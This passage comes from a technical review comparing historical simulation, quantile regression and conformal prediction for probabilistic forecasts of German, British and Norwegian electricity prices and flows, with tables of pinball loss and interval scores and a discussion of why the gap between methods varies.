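Quantile regression also had to estimate 13 coefficients per quantile level. By the rough *k*/*n* formula, the 12 additional coefficients should raise the CRPS by 1.1% to 1.6%, about the size of the gap between quantile regression and the best version of historical simulation. The regression's quantiles crossed in nearly 12% of its forecasts. Dudek and colleagues do not mention sorting the quantiles, which could have lowered the CRPS but not raised it.

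The methods ranked differently on calibration than on CRPS. Historical simulation with the ridge regression forecast on the original scale was the best calibrated of all the methods. The share of outcomes below its quantile forecasts differed from the nominal level by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.2 points on the log scale and 3.5 points for quantile regression on the original scale. Its CRPS was still worse because its offsets were the same in calm and turbulent markets.

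### British imbalance prices

When British electricity companies produce or use more or less than they contracted for, they settle the difference at the imbalance price. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the gap between this price and the day-ahead price. The researchers trained their models on half-hourly data from 2020 onwards, retrained them every month, and tested them on 2023.

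This is not a direct test of postprocessing. Quantile regression predicts each quantile from market data, such as recent trades and forecasts of demand, and never uses a finished point forecast. Historical simulation starts from a lasso regression on the same kind of data and adds quantiles of its residuals. A third method adds a normal distribution to the same lasso forecast. The table shows how much each reduced the average pinball loss compared with a quantile regression that had no trading data:

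| Method | 15.5 minutes ahead | 30 minutes ahead | 60 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso forecast with normal errors | 2.2% | −3.4% | −11.9% |
| Lasso forecast with historical simulation | 17.1% | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| Quantile regression with lasso | 20.4% | 16.0% | 6.9% |

(One passage of the paper describes the historical simulation version as needing no trading data, but the paper's overview of the models lists such data among its inputs.)

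Replacing the normal distribution with past residuals lowered the pinball loss by 12% to 15% without changing the point forecast. Switching from historical simulation to quantile regression lowered it by another 4% to 5%. Changing the shape of the error distribution therefore helped more here than letting the intervals vary with the market data.

Part of the remaining advantage of quantile regression came from its median forecasts, whose mean absolute error was 2.5% to 3.7% lower than that of historical simulation. It also had about 52,600 half-hours of training data before the test began, so estimating many coefficients reduced accuracy much less than it did with 364 days of German prices.

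### Power flows between Norway and Denmark

Norway's grid operator, Statnett, needs to predict how much balancing power will flow through its undersea cables to Denmark, so it can prevent overloads. Statnett compared ways of putting an 80% interval around a forecast from boosted trees. The test covered about 5,600 quarter-hours, or 58 days.

Statnett used the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus, for an 80% interval, ten times the distance of any miss. This equals ten times the sum of the pinball losses at the 10% and 90% levels, so lower is better:

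| Method | Average width (MW) | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, fitting residuals | 146 | 74% | 307 |
| Historical simulation, real forecast errors | 175 | 80% | 301 |
| Historical simulation, errors from similar forecasts | 153 | 78% | 301 |
| Historical simulation, last 20 errors | 148 | 56% | 413 |
| Conformal prediction, scaled errors | 155 | 78% | 269 |
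| Quantile regression with boosted trees | 151 | 80% | 218 |

(Statnett estimated the historical simulation quantiles from random draws of past errors, which adds a little noise.)

Quantile regression had a 28% lower score than historical simulation with real forecast errors, a much larger difference than in the German tests. But its trees used all the market data, including the cable's available capacity, while historical simulation used only the point forecast and past errors. A forecast of zero flow is nearly certain when no capacity is available in either direction, because the flow must then be zero, but it is very uncertain when there is plenty of capacity and prices are similar on both sides.

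Grouping past errors by the size of the forecast did not improve the score, which suggests that a quantile regression with the point forecast as its only predictor would not have helped much either. Scaling the errors with a model that used the market data did help, as did quantile regression averaging with two point forecasts, which scored 242. Statnett tried that method only briefly, but the result suggests that disagreement between forecasts was informative here too.

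### What explains the pattern

The gap depends largely on how informative the forecast is about the likely error. German electricity prices are the best example. In 2020, when prices were relatively low and stable, historical simulation did slightly better than quantile regression. It trailed by the most in 2023, after prices had fallen from the peak of the energy crisis.

Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is always 20% of the forecast. After a year of forecasts around 250 euros, historical simulation has a sample of errors with a standard deviation of 50 euros. If the forecast then falls to 100 euros, the right standard deviation is 20 euros, and using 50 instead raises the CRPS by 31%. A quantile regression that captures how the spread changes with the price can narrow its intervals immediately, before the old errors leave the window.

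The 2023 results for isotonic distributional regression fit this explanation. The method also adapts to the level of the forecast, and it had the lowest loss of all the methods in Lipiecki and Uniejewski's test that year. Conformal prediction does not adapt to the level, and its loss was within 1% of historical simulation's in every year.

The Bitcoin results are also consistent with this, since quantile regression lost its advantage once the log scale let historical simulation widen its intervals at high forecasts. None of the German price studies ran historical simulation on a log scale, which cannot handle negative prices. Dividing the errors by a predicted spread would still be possible, so these studies do not show that quantile regression beats a version of historical simulation that adapts to the forecast.

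### Shared authors and data

Bartosz Uniejewski is an author of all five studies described here that use German electricity data. The three that score price forecasts by year or by market all use German day-ahead prices, and their test periods overlap during the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022. If quantile regression happened to suit the crisis, it would look better in all three. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent tests would be.

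The studies calibrate each hour separately and mostly use windows of half a year or a year, which could also affect the results. Each study treats both methods equally in this respect, but the studies leave open how the methods would compare with a longer archive or seasonal windows.

The Bitcoin, British and Norwegian studies come from other groups, but none applied historical simulation and a one-predictor quantile regression to the same point forecast. The financial evidence is particularly limited because it covers only one asset and one test year.

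The M4 study and the Californian reserve test extend the evidence beyond European electricity, and quantile regression generally performed better in both. Only the Californian test is independent of this group, because Lipiecki also co-wrote the M4 study.
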